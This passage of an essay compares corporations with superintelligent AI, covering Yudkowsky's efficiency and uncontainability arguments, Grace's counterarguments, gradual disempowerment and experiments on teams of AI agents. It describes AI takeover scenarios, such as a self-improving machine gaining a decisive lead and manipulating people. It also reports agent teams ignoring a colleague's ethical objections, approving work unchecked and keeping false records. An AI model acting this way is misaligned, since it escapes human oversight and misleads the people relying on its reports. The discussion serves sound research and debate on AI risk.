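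The recent growth has been in public prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where anyone can bet. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* puts the industry's monthly volume at over $20 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Much of companies' attention has gone to the risk that employees will bet on inside information. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found that few of the more than 100 firms it contacted had explicit rules about prediction markets. *Using prediction market signals to improve forecasting* (Chandarana, Ahmed and Digwal, 2026) describes banks and financial technology firms that feed market prices into their own forecasts. There is no comparable sign that internal markets have spread. A public market can improve a bank's forecast of interest rates, but it's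 unlikely to help a company forecast when a secret product will launch.

A company with perfect forecasts would still need to come up with a strategy. Ford came close to using a market to make decisions when it dropped an in-car vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier from its plans, partly because of its employees' bets, but someone had to think of those features first. A company could also let people bet on what its share price would be under each of several plans, and cancel the bets on plans it did not adopt. This might help it choose among known plans, but nobody has found a way to use a market to come up with a better one. Yudkowsky's argument is strong here, because combining people's forecasts is much easier than combining their ability to plan.

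### Whether humans can foresee what a company might do

A related property is cognitive uncontainability, which an agent has if humans cannot imagine or search through everything it might do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The program is uncontainable within the game because the novice can't foresee its moves, but it is easy to contain in the wider world because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

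Superior intelligence is the usual cause of uncontainability, since anyone who could predict every move of a great chess program could play as well as it does. But a less capable system can also be uncontainable if it searches among possibilities that humans rarely consider. Yudkowsky calls uncontainability strong when the agent relies on facts that humans don't know. Someone in the 11th century might have understood a plan to cool a house with river water, but would not have recognized a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physics behind it.

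Yudkowsky argues that companies are generally containable because humans make their plans, though he makes an exception for a company whose researchers know secret facts about their field. A containable company can still escape control for a long time through secrecy. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Any car engineer could have thought of that trick, and regulators understood it once they found it. Yudkowsky's reason does not apply if machines that think very differently from humans make the plans.

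### Whether efficiency is the right test

A reader of Yudkowsky's article on efficiency objected that he had chosen the wrong threshold. Efficiency relative to humans means roughly being smarter than them in every way, but most arguments about the dangers of AI concern systems that are smarter in some ways. Becoming efficient doesn't change the kind of safety problem a system poses or the kind of economic value it has. Efficiency would be enough to produce many of the effects people worry about, but almost none of them require it. The reader concluded that Yudkowsky was mostly disputing a word, and had missed a chance to explain the alignment problem to people who already worry about companies.

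A reply in the same thread defends efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, a short answer to people who expect a very intelligent machine to overlook something obvious, and a way to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things such as companies. The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but adds that an AI that is efficient in no domain doesn't matter, since it could not even play superhuman chess.

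That last claim is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's own account of chess programs that were far better than any human and still made moves a human might improve on. A clearer counterexample is KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player, which evaluates certain ring-shaped groups of stones incorrectly. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 games out of 15 against it by exploiting this weakness. Superhuman ability can therefore come well before efficiency, and a machine could be very dangerous while still having faults that people can find. The objection defeats any argument that companies are harmless, or unlike AI in every important way, because they fail Yudkowsky's test.

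The objection does not support the claim that companies are as dangerous as a superintelligence would be. The objector allows that efficiency affects how hard it is for humans to do anything useful, and overseeing powerful systems is one of the useful things humans do. Critics can find a company's errors, and rivals can exploit them. If a system were efficient relative to everyone, no critic could expect to find a better plan than the system's own, and opponents could not count on it to make a mistake.

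The same reader thought that people reason better about AI if they picture an idealized corporation rather than an idealized human. The reader considered aligning AI much more important than aligning organizations, but expected many solutions for one to apply to the other. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*, a forum post, goes further and recommends testing alignment methods on companies. It singles out amplification, a proposal to build a strong system from many weaker ones that work together, and argues that a solution of this kind should also be able to run a company without its values drifting. This is a fair test of amplification, which organizes its parts much as a company organizes its staff, but it's less relevant to a single large mind.

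The history of attempts to control institutions may be useful for controlling AI even if no company is efficient. When someone posted Yudkowsky's argument under AI Impacts' article on human groups, a reply pointed out that efficiency is relative. Companies may not be efficient compared with markets, which pool the knowledge of many more people, but founders and lawmakers have often tried to constrain an institution that would later outthink them. One question in the article is whether such controls work only by making a group less capable, or whether some remain effective as the group becomes more intelligent. Controls that remain effective would be more valuable for AI, though according to the article, physical barriers, which can stop people from spreading, are less likely to stop software.

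## Goals, self-improvement and outside restraint

A slow company that makes obvious mistakes can still do great harm if it pursues a bad goal hard enough. Yudkowsky therefore asks whether a harmful company resembles a paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. He grants that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have acted psychopathically toward the outside world. But he argues that even a tobacco company consists entirely of people, who would balk at a plan to turn them into paperclips.

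Yudkowsky argues that companies rarely act together against what all their executives, directors, employees and shareholders want for themselves apart from money, though he can imagine a board talking itself into pressing a button that turns everything, including the directors, into paperclips. These people's aims also conflict, so a company doesn't even maximize profit consistently. For example, an executive may drop a profitable plan because it could land her in court.

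This restraint protects the people inside a company and whatever they care about. It did little for smokers, since a tobacco executive could sell cigarettes for thirty years without endangering himself. It also works only if the company's members foresee the harm. The argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a company would knowingly wipe out humanity, but little reason to doubt that it would knowingly kill many strangers.

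Companies also only sometimes follow convergent instrumental strategies, which are steps useful for almost any goal. A paperclip maximizer would always try to survive and gain resources, because doing so would let it make more paperclips. A company may fight hard against bankruptcy, but its executives may also be too lazy to respond to a competitor. Shareholders sometimes vote to break a company up because the pieces will sell for more than the whole. No one will do everything possible to keep the company alive or to protect its goal from change.

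### Rivals, governments and personal penalties

A company also faces other companies of its own size, alliances of larger ones, governments, the public and the trading partners it depends on. All of them consist of people who think as fast as its own staff and are at least as clever. Much of the pressure they apply falls on executives personally. If a company profited from having a rival's chief executive assassinated, its shareholders would collect most of the profit, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison.

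Personal penalties exist but are applied unevenly. An American court sentenced a Volkswagen manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison in 2017 for his part in the company's emissions fraud. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and none of them went to prison. The threat of punishment works better against a crime with an obvious victim and culprit than against harm spread over millions of people and several decades.

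Companies can also weaken the institutions that restrain them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the example of the tobacco industry's campaign to influence government policy and public attitudes. The industry delayed regulation for decades but did not escape it, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a company can be strong but never stronger than everyone else together.

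### Why companies do not improve themselves without limit

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a company to undergo runaway self-improvement, because human brains do nearly all of its thinking and it can't redesign them. No company has, for example, genetically engineered better executives. A company can rearrange its departments and write new rules, but he thinks such attempts tend to slow it down with bureaucracy.

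Robin Hanson had objected years earlier that people can improve their tools instead of their brains. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Recursion Magic*, he doubted that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than office workers were in 1950, especially at making better computer tools. Overcoming Bias' *Friendly Teams* applies the idea to UberTool, an imaginary firm whose tools improve one another so quickly that it can more or less take over the world.

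Hanson's test case was Doug Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and networked documents. The team was as good a candidate for UberTool as one could easily find, yet it took over nothing, and other companies made most of the money from its ideas. Tools can improve enormously, but the improvements spread to rivals, and people still have to use the tools.

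Companies might also improve by evolving, as animals do, without anyone planning it. Yudkowsky argued against this in 2007, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, using an equation named after the geneticist George Price. In its simplest form it reads:

change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Relative fitness is how many successors something leaves compared with the average. Suppose half of all companies have some useful habit and leave 1.2 successors each, while the others leave 0.8. The covariance between having the habit and relative fitness is 0.1, so if successors copy their parents exactly, the share with the habit rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. If only a fifth of successors copy their parent and the rest have a 50% chance of having the habit, the share rises to 52%, and a fifth of that gain carries over to the next generation.

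Companies don't copy themselves accurately. A company can spin off a new one, but its character depends heavily on a few key people, who can't be copied. DNA is copied with only about one error per hundred million letters. That accuracy lets a gene with a 3% advantage spread over 768 generations, after which other genes can build on it. Yudkowsky estimated that even if companies copied themselves perfectly, they would be at most ten generations into their evolution.

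Bankruptcy removes badly run companies, but eliminating seven out of eight provides only three bits of information, one for each halving of the field. A complex feature takes hundreds of bits to specify, and in a company those bits come from the people who design the feature.

A reader objected that companies don't need offspring because they can copy successful ideas from each other. Another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, a set of methods for finding the causes of defects, despite decades of promotion starting in the 1930s. Later evidence supports the reply. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that Indian textile plants became about 17% more productive within a year when consultants introduced standard management practices, which the owners could have copied long before. Companies do imitate each other, but slowly, and people still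 have to invent the ideas that companies copy.

A third reader made the point, more important for safety, that selection can have large effects without building anything complex. If one self-copying machine loses the circuit that stops it from copying, that change alone is enough for its descendants to take over. Likewise, a company that drops an expensive safeguard may beat its competitors immediately. Yudkowsky's argument shows that companies won't evolve a superhuman mind, but not that competition will leave their restraints in place.

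The argument from poor copying also depends on companies being made of people. A company staffed entirely by AI, like those Patel imagines in *What fully automated firms will look like*, could pass on its character with digital accuracy and so meet the condition that human companies most obviously lack. Patel was only 25% sure that his account was roughly right.

### The machine that does not have to bargain

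A superintelligent machine might rewrite the algorithms that do its thinking and use the improved ones to find further improvements. Yudkowsky thinks this could turn a small lead into a huge one. If the second-best AI project is two months behind, and the leading machine learns to think a thousand times as fast as a person, those two months give it more than 160 years of thinking time.

A self-improving AI with a large lead might overcome its lack of money and factories. Yudkowsky suggests that it could solve protein folding and design its own organisms, build molecular machines, or manipulate people with superhuman skill. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side cooperates because the other can retaliate in a later round. An AI that could take its opponent apart for atoms could then ignore this reason to cooperate.

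One of these examples has already been partly tested. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins very accurately, which was a scientific triumph but gave the company no power over its rivals. AlphaFold is a specialized tool with no plans of its own, so this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. It does show that solving a famous scientific problem is only one of many steps toward that kind of power.

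### Grace's argument from corporations

In 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used companies to test the reasoning behind fears of extinction. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the standard argument roughly as follows:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably pursue goals, because systems that pursue goals are useful.
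2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for humans. Safe and useful goals are hard to find, deadly goals that are useful for a while are easy to find, and nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goal they intend.
3. Such systems could take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable, and a goal like "maximize revenue" serves people for a while but might then harm them. A company has more resources and more total ability than any individual. The details about how engineers train AI don't carry over, but Grace doesn't think the argument needs them. The argument would therefore lead us to expect companies to destroy or displace humanity, but most people don't see them as that kind of threat.

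Grace suggests that companies may be less dangerous than AI because they consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and because they may not be smart or coherent enough to do as much harm. But then the standard argument has to include these reasons, because as it stands it applies equally to companies and AI. This doesn't show that AI is safe. Grace considers extinction from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could conclude that it's overwhelmingly likely.

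Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that companies have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Even Walmart, the largest private employer, has only about two million workers, or roughly one person in 4,000. A company might be dangerous if its members coordinated extremely well, but they share its aims only partly and are hard to coordinate. AI systems can become more capable without hiring anyone. Jenner and Treutlein add that economic competition might eventually lead to very bad outcomes even without AI, though much more slowly.

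This is a good reply, and it concedes Grace's main point by adding a premise about how far AI can grow. The standard argument then depends on whether that premise is true.

Another critic thought Grace had chosen the wrong organizations. The American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, so they are the better comparison for the most powerful AI systems. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power and caused disasters for millions of people. None has ruled everyone or lasted forever, but the critic thought new technology might change that.

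Companies may look harmless partly because governments keep them weak. The East India Company, which faced few such limits in India, had about 260,000 soldiers in the early 1800s and ruled much of the subcontinent until the British government took over in 1858. The history of large organizations is less reassuring than Grace's account suggests, although none has caused human extinction and all have depended on people who could refuse to cooperate.

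### Which of the missing premises are forecasts

Yudkowsky wrote his list about six years before Grace's article, and it contains most of what she asked for. His claims about companies are based mostly on observation, while those about the machine are of several kinds.

| Proposed difference | Evidence about companies | Basis of the claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| No human members to object | Companies need people to carry out their plans | True of any system that can act without people |
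| Can redesign its own thinking | Companies cannot redesign brains | Programmers can already change software, but how fast the gains would build up is a forecast |
| Gains a decisive lead | No company has outgrown all its rivals and governments | Forecast |
| Has no need to bargain | Companies depend on suppliers, customers and the law | Forecast, which depends on the lead |
| Pursues one goal without limit | Companies pursue profit inconsistently | True of a paperclip maximizer by definition, and a forecast about real AI |

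Yudkowsky acknowledges much of this. He writes that the machine "can potentially" do several of these things, and that its lead depends on how much ability each round of improvement adds.

The last row is the most doubtful. Grace points out that a system can reliably bring about a result without taking every opportunity to do so. For instance, an AI might run Walmart well and never consider conquering the world, because nobody built it to search that widely. Employers usually prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and customers may want the same from AI. Jenner and Treutlein answer that people will also want AI to do things no human can, and that succeeding at these will require strange new methods. Both pressures exist, and the list doesn't show which is stronger.

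### When AI replaces the people who act as the brake

The scenario in the first row of the table can happen without superintelligence. A company can lose human restraint gradually, one employee at a time. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2016, illustrates this with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to football practice.

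The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. Each change is profitable. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Production continues but no longer serves any human purpose. Alexander doubted that this would happen on a large scale except by accident, because humans would own the first companies in any such chain and would have no reason to pay for a pointless one.

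Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Oil-rich states that rely less on taxes are often less accountable to their citizens.

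If AI does this work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Rich AI companies can then influence the laws and opinions that might have restrained them, as the tobacco industry did. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way, and perhaps eventually the means to survive, even if no machine plots against them.

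Military systems show most clearly what would be lost if humans were no longer there to disobey. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can leave room for this kind of disobedience, and suggests that countries might even insist that their enemies keep humans in control.

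Keeping a person formally in charge may not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can have the legal right to switch a system off and still be unable to manage without it. Backup systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed handovers would make that right usable. People who stay in their jobs may also lose their own judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, considers teams of humans and AI whose work no longer reflects the values that humans alone would have brought to it. If such teams outcompete people working without AI, human restraint fails even though a human is still present.

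*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the main objection to the scenario, which is that people who lose their wages can still own shares, and governments can tax any income that goes to AI. If AI systems do what their owners want, a few people will probably gain enormous power, and it is hard to see why they would let themselves lose it. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

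That objection weakens the case for expecting extinction more than the case for worrying. A handful of owners would still balk at their own destruction, so some of the restraint Yudkowsky describes would remain. But it protected other people only because a company or an army needed thousands of members, some of whom cared about outsiders. That protection disappears when the owners need nobody's cooperation.

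Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but he finds nothing in their account that slows it, such as protest or organized resistance. He is right that people rarely accept large losses quietly, though resistance would have less force once employers and governments no longer needed the people resisting.

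Matthew Barnett questioned whether the outcome would be bad. In a comment under Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people regret. But aristocrats could still vote, work and own property afterwards, so the comparison holds only if humans would keep something similar.

### Whether teams of AI agents restrain one another

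AI workers might themselves restrain an organization if their developers have trained them to refuse unethical work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, mainly with Anthropic's Claude models. In ten of their twelve tasks, a simulated consulting firm had to propose a business plan, such as a way to raise a bank's profits. Each of these ten came from a real case in which a US agency had accused a company of breaking the law. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

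Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. An AI judge scored their consulting proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, but it was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

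The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the whole plan. And when an agent raised ethical concerns by email, its colleagues ignored it and then stopped writing to it. In the software teams, reviewers often approved work without checking it properly.

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. A team of agents gradually began keeping false records, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can strengthen their biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences, depending on group size.

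Shen and colleagues found that the ethics gap varied by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed as large as before in the news task. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. Better training can therefore help a team, but it may not.

Human companies also ignore people who object, but a human can take the objection outside the company. Jeffrey Wigand did this in 1996 when he told a television audience that his former employer, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had manipulated nicotine. The agents in the consulting firm could email only their colleagues. A company could give its agents a way to report concerns to an outsider or to stop a project, but this might cost it money. When Shen and colleagues told some agents to ignore ethics, teams with fewer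 such agents behaved more ethically and scored lower on business goals.
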